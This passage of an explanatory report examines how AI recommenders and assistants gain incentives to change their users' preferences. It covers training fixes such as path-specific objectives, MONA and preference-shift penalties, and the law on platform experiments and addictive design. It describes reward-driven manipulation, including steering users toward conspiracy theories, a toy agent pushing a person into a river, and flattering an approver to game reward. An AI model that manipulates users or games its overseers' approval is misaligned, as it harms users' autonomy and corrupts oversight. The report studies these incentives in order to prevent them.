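where EU(π; θ) is the total reward expected from the policy if version θ of the person scored every step. The rule covers every version that the system could bring about, including ones that never come to exist. ParetoUD then picks a policy that passes and that no other passing policy improves on for one version without making it worse for another.

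This is attractive because no version of the person can complain that the system made things worse. Real-time reward lacks this protection. In one of Carroll and colleagues' examples, the unchanged person scores inaction at 5 and influence at 0, and the changed person scores them at 25 and 20. Both would rather the system did nothing. But over 30 steps, real-time reward totals 150 for inaction and 585 for the best influencing plan, because the changed person scores both options higher.

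The trouble is that one objection is enough to block a policy. Suppose a system shows Bob conspiracy theories at *k* of 30 steps. Natural Bob scores each step of doing nothing at 10 and each conspiracy theory at −100, so his total is 300 − 110*k*. Even one conspiracy theory brings the total below the 300 he gives inaction. Bob as a conspiracy theorist would welcome all 30, but natural Bob's veto leaves inaction as the only option.

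A more capable system can produce more versions of a person, any of whom might reject what the system does. A stop-smoking app could fail this test because a version of the user who had relapsed no longer wanted to quit. Inaction always passes because the test compares each option with inaction.

The rule sometimes permits action. Carroll and colleagues describe Taylor, who can't decide whether to become a cook or a teacher. Taylor the cook and Taylor the teacher would disagree about which career is best, but both would agree with the undecided Taylor that staying undecided is worst, so the rule permits encouraging either career.

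*Constructive Alignment* goes too far in claiming that inaction always satisfies the full objective, since in Taylor's case ParetoUD rejects inaction in favor of either career. But its objection that the rule would probably recommend inaction in most real situations seems right. Carroll and colleagues reply that if no action passes, designers should perhaps ask whether to build the system at all. That question is fair for a news feed but harsh for a stop-smoking app.

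### What the numbers leave out

Diana, the tired woman whose AI trainer pesters her to exercise, is modeled with exactly the same numbers as Bob. Any rule that uses only the states, actions, probabilities and rewards must therefore treat the two alike. If Diana's change is an improvement and Bob's is a corruption, every such rule gets one of them wrong.

One could reply that the model is incomplete and a fuller one would distinguish the two cases. Carroll and colleagues agree in principle but doubt that designers could collect all the relevant information from real people. Their argument shows that a designer can't find the answer in the reward numbers, but there may still be one.

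One missing consideration is what people want to want. A smoker may crave a cigarette and wish the craving would go away. Franklin, Ashton and colleagues (2022), in *Recognising the importance of preference change*, call for research on such meta-preferences and on people's preferences about how their preferences change. They distinguish preference change in general from permissible change and from manipulation. If tired Diana wishes she enjoyed running, she has a reason to accept the trainer's help, whereas natural Bob has no similar reason to accept conspiracy theories.

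Meta-preferences can change too. The economist George, whose work Carroll and colleagues discuss, replies that most changes affect only first-order preferences, so meta-preferences can still serve as a standard. This works for the smoker, whose wish to quit outlasts many cravings. It works less well if a system changes both kinds of preference at once, for example by getting someone to scroll for hours and to think of themselves as a person who loves scrolling.

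### How the change comes about

Whether a change is legitimate also depends on how it happens. A pupil who comes to love history by arguing about it has changed through their own reasoning, and could have stopped or disagreed along the way. Someone whose feed slowly fills with history because it keeps them scrolling may acquire the same taste without considering whether they want it.

Accounts of manipulation try to describe the difference between legitimate and illegitimate changes. Carroll and colleagues (2023) consider whether a system has an incentive to influence people, whether it acts as if it intended to, whether the influence is hidden, and whether it does harm. *Strengthening the EU AI Act* (2023) warns that a ban focused on distorted behavior could miss a system that changes people's preferences without immediately changing what they do.

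In therapy, respect for a person's reasoning is part of the treatment. Nunes Vilaza and McCashin (2021), in *Is the Automation of Digital Mental Health Ethical?*, explain that cognitive behavioral therapy helps clients identify and challenge their own distorted thoughts, so it relies on their autonomy to produce change. A therapy chatbot could instead use a client's trust to sell them something, and the client might find that conversation just as supportive.

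Medical researchers face a similar problem before a trial starts, because they need people to want to join. *Changing patient preferences toward better trial recruitment* (Al, Hey and colleagues, 2023) discusses a trial of ways to help pregnant women quit smoking. An advertisement said that over 2,000 future mothers had already visited the website, which appeals to people's tendency to follow others. The website warned women that they might "miss out" on eight free counseling sessions, because people dislike losing something more than they like gaining it. Together with similar techniques, these messages nearly tripled enrollment.

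Al and colleagues don't think such techniques necessarily violate autonomy, since every decision mixes deliberation with other influences. They draw on the philosopher Christman, who considers a choice authentic if the person wouldn't reject it after reflecting critically on the process that led to it. This test is better than asking whether people are glad of the result. Pettigrew similarly points out that someone who wants to make their own mistakes may be glad of a choice but not glad that a nudge produced it.

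Christman's test is hard to apply to a recommender because users can't reflect on a process they can't see. Designers would have to tell them what the system was trying to change and how. A reminder to brush your teeth still works on someone who knows its purpose, but a recommender that showed people opposing articles to make them more partisan would probably have less influence on a user who knew the plan.

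Al and colleagues suggest that ethics committees use a "daily-life standard", which presumes that an influence is acceptable if it resembles uncontroversial ones that people routinely meet. This seems reasonable for a single advertisement but would be a weak check on feeds. Hours of personalized content are already part of daily life, so the standard would depend mostly on which influences count as uncontroversial. An influence can also be harmless once but harmful after thousands of adjustments to one person's reactions.

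They also treat regret as a warning sign that someone lacked autonomy, and want researchers to collect participants' accounts of their experiences. Regret is useful evidence, but its absence proves little, as Pettigrew's contented parent shows.

Reversibility has a similar limit. People who dislike what a system is doing to them can escape if they can switch it off. Bob can leave whenever he likes, but once he has become a conspiracy theorist he no longer wants to. Being able to leave therefore protects people most early on, or when the change doesn't weaken their desire to leave.

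*Constructive Alignment* proposes limiting how far and how fast a system may shift someone's preferences, and barring it from increasing the factual errors on which those preferences rest. It would also require that people endorse the result, that their short-term wants not undermine their deeper values, and that the system keep their options open when what they want is unclear. Together, these safeguards cover more than any single standard, but the paper does not yet quantify the limits, and a cap on change would restrict a good therapist as much as a bad recommendation feed.

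### What consent settles

Participants in the Oralytics trial agreed to ten weeks of prompts meant to improve their brushing. They knew how the prompts were meant to change them, and they could endorse that goal both before and afterwards. If Diana had hired her trainer to get her off the couch, the pestering would be similarly legitimate, even on evenings when she hated it. Consent can therefore distinguish between cases that have identical rewards.

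Most users of a feed have never chosen how it should change them. Someone may join X to follow football and, after seven weeks of its algorithm, give slightly more weight to conservative policies. They didn't ask for that by accepting the terms of service. The change isn't automatically wrong, since friends and books also change people who never asked to be changed, but the company can't defend it by saying the user wanted it.

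Having no settled direction can be worth protecting. The Oxford Uehiro Centre's *Nudges and incomplete preferences* (2022) describes "formative autonomy", which people exercise when they decide what they value or what kind of person to be. A nudge towards one career can make someone drift into it without making that decision. Taylor's assistant could do this. Every version of Taylor would prefer the result to staying stuck, but Taylor would still have lost the chance to decide.

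Clearly agreeing to a change doesn't mean agreeing to every method of producing it. Someone who agreed to brush more hasn't agreed to let an app frighten them about losing their teeth, or to become unable to brush without reminders. Influence may also have produced the consent itself. Al and colleagues cite a survey in which women whose doctors advised them to join a breast cancer prevention trial were 13 times as likely to do so as those whose doctors advised against it. The doctors may have given good advice, but patients can also fear that refusing will affect their care. Al and colleagues therefore want researchers to disclose their persuasive techniques to ethics committees and to avoid paying doctors a fee for each recruit.

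People also change their minds after consenting. Carroll and colleagues describe Alice, who asks her AI assistant to help her eat healthily and to refuse any later request for unhealthy food. Later she tells it to forget that and order fast food. Health trials generally let participants act on the later preference, by turning off the notifications or leaving. This protects people from a system they have come to dislike, and it does little harm in the case of a toothbrushing app. But for someone trying to overcome an addiction, the help can stop during the craving it was meant to get them through.

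## Can a system be trained so that it has no reason to change its user?

In principle, a system can be trained to have no reason to change its user if training stops crediting it with reward that results from changes in the user. But the system may still change people by accident, and the method needs an estimate of how each user would have developed otherwise. Another approach is to estimate how much the system changes its users and subtract a penalty for that change from its score. Researchers have tested both approaches on simulated users.

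### Leaving the changed user out of the score

Farquhar and colleagues call part of the world "delicate" if designers can't easily say what it should be like and a system could easily do harm by acting on it deliberately. A person's political beliefs are an example, since few designers would want to rank them in a reward function. A market price is another, because the law may forbid a trading system from moving it on purpose.

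The rest of the world is "robust", meaning that designers know how to reward or price it. The bandwidth that a video feed uses would be robust. Ordinary training scores an action *a* by

E[U(a, Z(a))],

where U is the total reward and Z(a) is the delicate state that follows from the action. A path-specific objective scores the same action by

E[U(a, Z(ā))],

where ā is a default action. The robust part of the world responds to the action under consideration, while the delicate part develops as it would have under the default. In a causal influence diagram, this cuts every path from the action to the delicate state, so the system has no instrumental control incentive over that state.

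Under this approach, with ordinary service as the default, the app's 30-day nudging plan scores 8.4 opens instead of 16.5. Ordinary service scores 9, so it becomes the better plan.

Farquhar and colleagues illustrate the method with an agent that wants to reach an ice cream before it melts. A person is standing on the short path, beside a river. The agent can do three things:

| Action | Person on the path | Person in the river |
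|---|---|---|
| Take the long way | 1 point, and the episode ends | 1 point, and the episode ends |
| Take the short way | Nothing happens | 10 points, and the episode ends |
| Barge | The person falls into the river, 0 points | Nothing happens |

An ordinary agent pushes the person into the river, takes the short way, and earns 10. The path-specific agent treats the person's position as delicate and scores every plan as if the person stayed on the path. Pushing the person then gains it nothing, so it takes the long way and earns 1.

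A designer could get the same result here by subtracting 11 points for barging, which would bring the ordinary agent's total down to −1. That works because the harm in pushing people into rivers is obvious. The path-specific objective is meant for cases where nobody can specify the right penalty.

If the person falls in for some other reason, the path-specific agent takes the short way, because its score depends on where the person actually is when it decides. Farquhar and colleagues tested this with an agent that acted at random a tenth of the time, sometimes barging by accident. It averaged 1.43 points, or 0.9 after the penalty for barging. This partly addresses Kasirzadeh and Evans' worry that a recommender scored on someone's old tastes would ignore an interest they developed on their own. But the agent is only indifferent to the person's position, so although it has no reason to push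 them in, it also has no reason to help them out.

### Choosing the default

The objective requires a designer to say what would have happened to the user otherwise. Farquhar and colleagues described three ways to do this and tried each on a simulated news site.

| Default | How the designer sets the user state | On the simulated news site |
|---|---|---|
| Policy baseline | Simulate the user under a trusted policy | Readers get random articles |
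| State baseline | Apply a rule for how users normally change | Each reader's favorite topic grows slightly more appealing at every step |
| Fixed state | Assume the user stays the same | Readers keep their initial interests |

They consider the policy baseline the most principled, but it requires a good simulation of the whole system. A fixed-state baseline is easier to set up and makes the most sense when people would change little anyway.

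A frozen preference model, which rewards the system according to a person's original tastes, is a version of the fixed state. It removes the direct reason to change those tastes, but it can also keep them from changing. Suppose Bob is already a conspiracy theorist when the designer fits the model. As Carroll and colleagues pointed out in 2024, the best policy is then to keep showing him conspiracy theories. If he lost interest by chance, the system would steer him back to them, because the frozen model would still score each one at +100.

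Updating the model more often would let the system keep up as people change. But if the new model is based on clicks the system influenced, changing the user can again raise the system's score. A company that updated its model every week and kept the best-scoring version of its recommender every month could select a version that had shifted people's tastes before an update.

The designer also has to choose which parts of the user are delicate, and treating every part as delicate can backfire. In the earlier clickbait example, one piece of clickbait was enough to destroy a user's trust. If the objective holds trust fixed, daily clickbait scores 15 opens over 30 days and honest items score 9. The app would choose clickbait but get only 3.4 opens. A health app would have the same problem if its objective left out how tired people were of its prompts.

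Farquhar and colleagues avoided this on the news site by treating readers' interests as delicate but their loyalty (how often they visited) as robust. They consider it fair for a site to build loyalty through good service. That seems reasonable for a news site but would be riskier for a companion chatbot, whose users may return because they have become dependent on it.

### Less drift, but not none

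Farquhar and colleagues used the simulated news site that Krueger and colleagues had built, in which readers grow more interested in whatever they see. Selecting the best recommenders every ten steps had given the recommenders a reason to change their readers, so Farquhar and colleagues changed the selection score to judge each recommender as if its readers' interests had followed the default.

Over 2,000 steps, all three defaults reduced the drift in readers' interests by similar amounts, though the policy baseline reduced it slightly more. Accuracy barely fell, readers' loyalty changed about as much as before, and training took less than 15% longer.

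The path-specific objective removed the reward for changing readers, but their interests still drifted in the simulation. Even a recommender that chose articles at random caused some drift, and an accurate one caused more because it kept showing readers the same topics.

Removing the incentive is therefore enough only if the delicate state is what Farquhar and colleagues call stable, meaning that side effects are unlikely to do harm. They compare such a state to a puzzle box, which opens if someone presses the right spots but not if they fumble with it. Stability is hard to prove, although one example of harm can show that a state is unstable.

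They suggest that political beliefs might be fairly stable because people already face influences from many directions. The seven-week experiment on X gives some reason to doubt this, because the algorithmic feed shifted people's policy priorities. There is no evidence that the feed's training rewarded that shift.

### Moving the learner before it can benefit

Krueger and colleagues had earlier proposed a simpler method called context swapping, which rotates learners among separate copies of the environment. If a learner gives up reward now to improve its future conditions, another learner gets the benefit.

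The company that keeps the best of its 20 recommenders after a month could divide its users into 20 groups and move each recommender to a new group every day. A recommender that nudges users on its first three days would then nudge three different groups once each. If a group did change, the recommenders that served it next would get the extra opens. But each recommender would return to its first group after 20 days, so the company would need more than 30 groups to prevent this within the month.

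In Krueger and colleagues' two simple tests, context swapping reduced the unwanted behavior almost to the level of learners trained without selection. It also stopped the failures they had seen in Q-learning. The main exception was in the prisoner's dilemma, where groups of ten learners with selection after every step still cooperated up to 20% of the time.

The method didn't noticeably reduce drift on the simulated news site. Krueger and colleagues think it is unsuited to that setting because the groups of readers become less alike, so a recommender that works well for one group may not work for the next. When Farquhar and colleagues repeated the test, swapping slowed learning at first, which reduced the drift. Later it made the recommenders more accurate, and readers ended up drifting more.

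Farquhar and colleagues regard context swapping as a restricted form of path-specific objective with a policy baseline. Swapping weakens the incentive to change users but doesn't remove it, because learners eventually return to the same groups. A proper baseline would also require the groups to start from the same state before each decision, but they diverge.

### Why randomization can't supply everything

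Farquhar and colleagues explain that experiments can identify path-specific effects over a single time step, but generally not over several. This limits a company's ability to calculate a path-specific score from a micro-randomized trial.

The difficulty arises when something robust affects the reward directly and also affects the user's tastes. Suppose a feed shows a gardening video by default but can show a political video instead. Some viewers join a discussion group after watching either video. Joining puts the group's posts in their feed the next day and also gives them a taste for discussion. They open a post only if it is in their feed and they have a taste for discussion.

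The path-specific score for the political video combines two histories of the same person. It depends on whether they would have joined the group after the political video, which determines whether they get the post, and on whether they would have joined after the gardening video, which determines their taste.

Suppose a trial shows each person either a political video or a gardening video, and half of each video's viewers join. If the same people would join after either video, half of all viewers would have both the post and the taste, and the score would be 0.5 opens per person. If everyone would join after one video but not the other, nobody would have both, and the score would be 0. The trial's results would be the same in both cases, because each person saw only one video. Showing them the other video later may not reveal which case is true, since the first may already have changed them.

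If researchers can measure the relevant tastes, a trial can still supply part of what the method needs, because a comparison group can show how those tastes develop on average under the default policy. But a trial can't show how one person's responses to two different actions are related. In a simulation, a designer can simulate the same person under both actions with the same random events. For real people, the designer has to make assumptions that the trial can't check.

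Even a rough estimate of the default removes the incentive, as long as the estimate doesn't depend on what the system does. An error could make the feed serve people badly, but it wouldn't create a new incentive to change them.

*MONA* (2025) trains an agent to choose each action for its immediate reward plus an approval score, without planning over several steps. The approval score can take the action's longer-term consequences into account. The paper proves that an ordinary reinforcement learning agent has an incentive to control all later states and rewards, while an agent trained this way has an incentive to control only the state and rewards that come directly from its current action.

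The method addresses multi-step cheating, so it would remove the app's reason to send the first of three nudges, as long as the approval score didn't favor nudging. It wouldn't remove the incentive to flatter someone within a single step. If the user gives the approval, the agent can still gain by influencing them just before they do.

### Putting a price on change

In their 2022 paper, Carroll and colleagues take the other approach and penalize changes in users, whether or not the system had a reason to cause them. They propose that a company forecast how a new recommender would change people before releasing it. Their method uses records of the lists of items that earlier recommenders showed and what people chose from them:

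1. A neural network reads a user's history and estimates their current preferences.
2. A choice model, which the researchers specify in advance, uses those preferences to predict what the user will pick from the next list.
3. Training adjusts the network until its predictions match the choices people actually made.
4. To forecast the effect of a new recommender, the researchers let it make a list, draw a simulated choice from the model, add both to the history and repeat.

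The company then needs a standard for judging the forecast. Carroll and colleagues name a few "safe shifts" that they trust not to be especially harmful, and penalize departures from them, without trying to define good changes. One safe shift is no change. Another is the "natural" change that would occur if the person saw random recommendations, which stands in for how the person would change without a recommender.

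They measure the distance between a user's forecast preferences, *u*ₜ, and the safe ones by

D = Σ E[xₜᵀuₜ − xₜᵀuₜˢᵃᶠᵉ],

where *x*ₜ is the item that the user chooses at step *t*. Suppose a feed has turned a gardener with preferences of 0.2 for politics and 0.8 for gardening into someone with the reverse. A political article is now worth 0.8 to them but would have been worth 0.2 before, so it adds 0.6 to the distance.

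The training objective is total engagement minus a weighted penalty for each distance. Because each distance includes engagement itself, this simplifies to maximizing

Σ E[xₜᵀuₜ + ν₁ xₜᵀu₀ + ν₂ xₜᵀuₜʳⁿᵈ].

Here *u*₀ is the user's initial preferences, *u*ₜʳⁿᵈ is their preferences under random recommendations, and ν₁ and ν₂ are weights. The researchers set both weights to 1. If the gardener's tastes would naturally have stayed the same, showing political articles to the converted reader scores 0.8 + 0.2 + 0.2 = 1.2 per article. Showing gardening articles to the unchanged reader scores 0.8 + 0.8 + 0.8 = 2.4 per article, so the feed does better by leaving the reader's tastes alone.

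The table shows the results when the researchers trained recommenders directly on their simulated users, whose preferences they knew exactly. Each figure is a total over a ten-step episode.

| Measure | Short-sighted, no penalty | Long-horizon, no penalty | Short-sighted, penalty | Long-horizon, penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Engagement | 5.71 | 7.49 | 6.20 | 5.28 |
| Value by initial preferences | 1.99 | −0.08 | 3.61 | 6.21 |
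| Value by natural preferences | 2.01 | −1.09 | 3.10 | 4.57 |
| Combined score | 9.69 | 6.33 | 12.90 | 16.05 |

The penalty raised the long-horizon recommender's combined score from 6.33 to 16.05 but lowered engagement from 7.49 to 5.28. Carroll and colleagues call the loss of engagement slight, but it is about 30%, which few companies would willingly accept.

The improvement in the combined score is partly to be expected, because the penalized recommender trained on the same sum that the researchers used to judge it. Plots of the users' preferences provide more independent support, since they show those preferences staying closer to both the initial and the natural ones.

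The penalized recommender's choices also scored higher under users' initial preferences (6.21) than under their current ones (5.28). Users had changed somewhat despite the penalty, and the recommender was partly serving their earlier preferences. Carroll and colleagues recognize that penalizing only distance from initial preferences could train a system to keep people the same, which is partly why they also include natural change.

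Natural changes in preferences aren't neutral either. In this simulation, random recommendations moved most users towards one part of the preference range, while the unpenalized long-horizon recommender moved them towards another. The researchers trusted the first change because no recommender had steered it, but they hadn't shown that it was better for anyone.

The distance can also miss a change in a taste that the feed doesn't serve. If the gardener's interest in politics rose from 0.2 to 0.8, but they liked gardening as much as before and chose only gardening articles, the distance would be zero.

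### Reading tastes from choices

A real company can't look up its users' preferences, so Carroll and colleagues repeated the test using only recorded choices. A penalized recommender trained entirely on the model learned from those choices got a true combined score of 15.52, close to the 16.05 it could reach with direct access to users.

The learned model was less accurate for the unpenalized recommenders, which most needed checking. It estimated a combined score of 8.91 for the unpenalized long-horizon recommender, when the true score was 6.33. For an unpenalized recommender trained on the model itself, it estimated 7.17, more than twice the true score of 3.36. It still ranked the penalized recommenders above the unpenalized ones, so a company could use such a model to compare two designs, but a good score would not prove that a design was safe.

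The records in this test also made it easier than usual to tell whether people's tastes led to the recommendations or the other way round. In half of them, the recommender picked each list at random from a fixed set. In the other half, it showed an even mix of content 80% of the time and a random list otherwise. Chance decided what people saw, much as in a micro-randomized trial. On a real platform, people mostly see what a recommender already expects them to like.

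Even random lists don't remove the need for a choice model. Carroll and colleagues assume that the probability of choosing an item rises with e^(β*x*ᵀ*u*), where β measures how consistently people choose what they like best. Suppose someone picks politics over gardening 70% of the time when both are equally available. They would produce the same clicks whether they preferred politics by 0.85 and chose rather erratically (β = 1) or preferred it by 0.21 and chose consistently (β = 4).

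If the same person later picks politics 97% of the time, their preference may have grown stronger, or they may have become more consistent. The difference matters in this simulation because the unpenalized recommender gained by moving users to preferences that made them choose more consistently.

When the researchers deliberately used a somewhat inaccurate choice model, the estimates were still fairly good, but they got worse when the error was larger. An inaccurate choice model also predicted choices less well, which could help a company detect the problem. But good predictions wouldn't prove that the estimated preferences were correct, since different preferences can lead to the same choices.

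Most users have also used recommenders for years, so their preferences at the start of the records may differ from the ones they had before. Carroll and colleagues estimate a person's initial preferences from their later choices, then simulate how those preferences would have developed under another policy. In their tests, working backwards was generally less accurate than predicting forwards. The method also can't recover what a person liked before joining the platform unless the records and the model contain enough information about that time.

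### A limit instead of a price

A penalty still lets a system change people when the gain in engagement is large enough. If the converted gardener valued political articles at 2.5 instead of 0.8, showing those articles would score 2.5 + 0.2 + 0.2 = 2.9 per article, compared with 2.4 for leaving the gardener alone. Over a long enough period, the penalized feed would therefore gain by converting the gardener.

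*Constructive Alignment* instead proposes a fixed limit on influence. At each step it compares the average preferences expected under the system's policy, π, with those expected under a baseline policy, π₀:

Δ(t) = d(E[θₜ | π], E[θₜ | π₀]).

Here θₜ is the person's preferences and *d* is a measure of distance. The policy is allowed only if Δ(t) never exceeds a maximum δ and the sum of Δ(t) over all steps stays within a budget B, no matter how much engagement the system would gain by exceeding these limits.

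The paper describes δ as a limit on the speed of change, but the formula limits how far the person is from the baseline at any one time. A system could move the person by the full δ in a single step. The budget counts a lasting change again at every step. With a budget of 3, a lasting shift of 0.1 would use it up in 30 steps, even if the person was happy with the result.

Comparing averages can also hide large changes. Suppose a policy is equally likely to move a centrist one point to the left or one point to the right, while the baseline leaves them in the center. The expected position is the same under both policies, so Δ is zero, even though the first policy is certain to move the person away from the center. Comparing the full range of likely outcomes would reveal the change, but a company would have to estimate that range for each person.

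## What rules bind commercial systems that experiment on their users?

In the US and the EU, a company can usually test a new feed or notification on its users without outside approval. The law mostly applies later, if the product harms or misleads people. The table compares this with a registered health trial such as Oralytics.

| | Registered health trial | Typical product experiment |
|---|---|---|
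| Who approves it | An independent ethics board | The company |
| What people agree to | This particular study, after researchers explain its purpose and risks | General terms of service |
| What counts as harm | Risks listed in the plan, and any serious illness or injury during the trial | Whatever the company decides to measure |
| Who can stop it | The researchers, the ethics board and, for themselves, the participants | The company, unless a court or regulator steps in |
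| What becomes public | The plan, before the trial starts, and usually the results | Usually nothing |

### The Facebook experiment

The gap became widely known in 2014 because Facebook published one of its experiments. *Experimental evidence of massive-scale emotional contagion through social networks* (Kramer, Guillory and Hancock, 2014) describes how the company changed the news feeds of 689,003 people for a week in January 2012. Kramer worked at Facebook, and the other two were at Cornell University when the study took place.

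Software classed a post as positive or negative if it contained at least one positive or negative word from a list. One group saw fewer of their friends' positive posts, and another saw fewer negative ones. Each time a user's feed loaded, each post of that kind had a 10% to 90% chance of being left out, depending on the user. Each group had its own control group, whose feeds lost a similar share of posts at random.

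The researchers then counted the emotional words in people's own posts. Among people who saw fewer positive posts, the share of positive words fell by 0.1 percentage points (one word in a thousand) and the share of negative words rose by 0.04. Among those who saw fewer negative posts, negative words fell by 0.07 points and positive words rose by 0.06.

Word counts are also a rough guide to feelings, since people may simply match the tone of what they read. Kramer and colleagues reply that copying alone can't explain why people wrote more positive words after seeing fewer negative posts. They didn't test whether the change lasted.

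People in the experiment also wrote 3.3% fewer words when the feed hid positive posts, and 0.3% fewer when it hid negative ones. Training a feed to make people write more would therefore have rewarded it for continuing to show positive posts, whether or not this was good for anyone's mood.

Most of the dispute was about consent. The paper said that users had given informed consent by accepting Facebook's Data Use Policy when they created their accounts. Cornell's ethics board had decided that the project fell outside its program because Facebook ran the experiment for internal purposes.

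The journal let the paper stand, but its editor-in-chief, Verma, published an *Editorial Expression of Concern and Correction*. Verma wrote that Facebook, as a private company, did not have to follow the federal rules on research with people. Verma was still concerned that Facebook might not have fully respected the principles of informed consent and letting people opt out.

### When US research rules apply to companies

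The Common Rule, the set of US federal rules for research on people, generally requires ethics review and informed consent. It applies to research that a participating federal agency conducts or funds, so a company must follow it if it takes federal research money. The Food and Drug Administration has similar rules for trials of drugs and medical devices, even when a company pays for the trial. Maryland extends the federal rules to all research on people in the state.

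A company that tests its own feed with its own money usually falls outside the federal rules. The Common Rule also defines research as work designed to contribute to generalizable knowledge, and comparing two layouts to pick the better one may not qualify. This can discourage companies from publishing their findings, because publication makes the work look more like research.

Ethics review might not have stopped the Facebook study. A board can waive consent if a study poses minimal risk and could not practicably be done without the waiver. But a board could have asked the researchers to exclude minors or to tell people afterwards what had happened.

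### Withheld safeguards and placebo buttons

More recent experiments at TikTok involved greater risks. *Senators press TikTok over withholding of safety features for some users* (Reddick, 2026) describes a confidential company document obtained by Bloomberg. TikTok had changed its algorithm to prevent repeated exposure to harmful subjects, but withheld the change from a control group of about 10% of its users. *TikTok's safety experiment* (Stanciuc, 2026) puts the size of that group at 15 million in the US.

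One of them was a 16-year-old who died by suicide in 2022. TikTok's review found that he had viewed more than 7,500 videos in his last two weeks, 73% of them about sadness or personal struggles. We can't tell from the review whether the safeguard would have saved him.

Health trials also withhold treatments from control groups, often because there is no other good way to learn whether a treatment works. But their participants know they may be in the control group, and a safety board can recommend ending the trial if one group is being harmed. Neither protection appears in the published accounts of TikTok's experiment.

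*TikTok gave teens, children placebo safety feature in experiment, New York alleges* (Jones, 2026) reports on another set of tests, described in a lawsuit by New York's attorney general. The lawsuit alleges that in 2023, thousands of users turned on a tool meant to reset their recommendations, and TikTok gave them a version that did nothing. The company allegedly compared these users with people who got the working tool, measuring time on the app and the effect on ad revenue. A product manager objected that a placebo conflicted with a feature meant to give people control, but the tests went ahead.

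TikTok has broadly denied New York's allegations. A spokesperson said that TikTok, like most companies, regularly tests new features to understand how they work in the real world.

A strong argument for testing changes on some users is that a company would otherwise have to drop them or release them to everyone with less idea of what they will do. Google's ad experiments, for instance, led the company to show people fewer ads. Large platforms also test so many small changes that no ethics board could examine them all.

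This is a good argument against sending every new button to a review board, but a much weaker one against reviewing tests that withhold a safeguard, involve children or try to change people's moods. The Common Rule already sorts studies by risk. It exempts some low-risk research and allows a single reviewer to approve certain other studies that pose minimal risk.

But reviewing individual experiments would miss much of what a learning system does. A bandit algorithm constantly tries different options on people, and engineers wouldn't normally list each attempt as an experiment. If an app's algorithm learned by trial and error that three nudges in a row made people open the app more, there might be no separate test to review. A board would have to review the learning algorithm in advance, as boards do in health trials.

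### What EU law prohibits

EU law focuses on what a system does to people. Since February 2025, Article 5 of the AI Act has banned AI systems that meet all of these conditions:

- The system uses subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques.
- Its objective or effect is to materially distort people's behavior by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision.
- People take a decision they would not otherwise have taken.
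- This causes significant harm, or is reasonably likely to.

A related ban covers systems that exploit vulnerabilities due to age, disability or a specific social or economic situation. Here too, the objective or effect must be to materially distort behavior in a way that causes or is likely to cause significant harm. The list of vulnerabilities is narrow. Williams and colleagues trained a chatbot to single out gullible users, and gullibility alone isn't on the list, although a gambling disorder might count as a disability.

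The European Commission has published guidelines on these bans, though the law firm DLA Piper (2025) notes that they aren't binding. Privacy World's *The European Commission's Guidance on Prohibited AI Practices* (2025) explains that the Act exempts research and testing before a system's release, but not real-world testing. A company therefore can't use this exemption to experiment on its live users.

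The Digital Services Act can apply without proof of manipulation. Article 27 requires online platforms to explain the main factors that determine their recommendations and any options users have for changing those factors. Article 38 requires very large platforms, those with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, to offer a version of each recommender that doesn't use profiling.

These provisions help users but reveal little about user tampering. A platform could truthfully state that its feed depends on likes and viewing time without knowing whether the feed had learned to change what people like. Switching to the option without profiling also may not undo earlier changes. On X, for example, people may have kept following accounts the algorithm had introduced to them.

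Articles 34 and 35 go further by requiring very large platforms to assess and reduce "systemic risks", including serious harm to people's physical and mental well-being, and to consider how their recommenders contribute. They must do this every year and before launching features likely to have a critical impact on those risks.

### European cases against addictive design

The European Commission has used these duties against both TikTok and Meta. According to *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's addictive design in breach* (2026), TikTok hadn't properly assessed the risks of infinite scroll, autoplay, notifications and its personalized recommender, and had disregarded signs of compulsive use, such as how long minors spent on the app at night. The Commission made similar criticisms of Meta in *Commission preliminarily finds the addictive design of Instagram and Facebook in breach* (July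 2026).

In November, the Commission issued findings about the "rabbit holes" that TikTok's feed can create by showing people more and more of what they have already watched. Martin (2026), in *EU accuses TikTok of trapping users in harmful 'rabbit holes'*, reports that officials believe this is the first enforcement action anywhere to directly challenge a major platform's engagement-based recommender. The officials focused on legal videos that may seem harmless on their own but can do damage when repeated. They also found that TikTok's tools for escaping a rabbit hole don't work well, for example because tapping "not interested" stops having an effect after a while.

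All three sets of findings are preliminary, and the companies can contest them before the Commission makes a final decision. If the Commission confirms a breach, it can fine the company up to 6% of its global annual revenue. TikTok called the February findings "categorically false" (Stokel-Walker, *The EU Wants to Label 'Addictive Design' a Systemic Risk*, 2026) and the November ones "fundamentally inaccurate" (Euronews, *EU tells TikTok to change 'harmful' feed over 'rabbit hole effect'*, 2026). Verfassungsblog's *Press-Release Governance* (2026) calls the legal basis of the Meta case contestable.

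The Commission wants TikTok to rely on what users explicitly say they want instead of signals such as viewing time. This should help people who watch upsetting videos without wanting more of them. But it wouldn't remove the incentive to change people, because users might sincerely ask for more of what the feed shows them after it has changed their tastes.

A proposed EU law, the KIDS Act, would stop platforms from relying only on engagement signals when they recommend content to children. It would also set design rules for AI chatbots (Dreyer, *Der geplante EU KIDS Act*). The European Parliament and member states still have to agree to it (Smalley, 2026, *European Commission set to push social media restrictions, safety requirements into law*).

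### American lawsuits and state laws

In the US, much of the pressure comes from lawsuits. A Los Angeles jury found Meta and Google, which owns YouTube, liable for harming the mental health of a young woman who said she had become addicted to their platforms as a child. The jury decided that Meta had designed its platforms to hook young users without concern for their well-being, according to the Associated Press' *Meta appeals landmark jury verdict that found it to blame* (2026).

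Law360's *Meta, YouTube Lose Bid To Void $6M Addiction Verdict* reports that the judge refused to overturn the $6 million verdict. Meta appealed in July 2026, and ABC News' *YouTube joins Meta in appealing jury verdict over users' social media addiction* (2026) reports that YouTube also appealed.

States are also suing, and New York's case against TikTok is one of more than two dozen. In September 2026, TikTok settled Alabama's case for up to $300 million and agreed to change how the app works for teenagers there. Four state attorneys general took Meta to trial in August, accusing it of deliberately making its products addictive to minors.

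Courts have said less about companion chatbots. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a mother sued over the death of her 14-year-old son, who had formed an intense attachment to a chatbot. A federal judge in Florida allowed most of the claims to proceed in May 2025, including claims that the app was a defective product. Character Technologies and Google agreed to settle in January 2026, before any verdict.

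Some states have also passed laws about particular features. In 2024, New York and California restricted companies from showing minors personalized "addictive feeds" without a parent's consent. A 2025 California law requires operators of companion chatbots to have a procedure for responding to users who express suicidal thoughts, and to remind users they know to be minors, at least every three hours, to take a break. Reddick reports that a federal bill, the Kids Online Safety Act, passed a Senate committee in August 2026 but was unlikely to become law in that session.

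### Do the rules reach a system that nobody told to manipulate?

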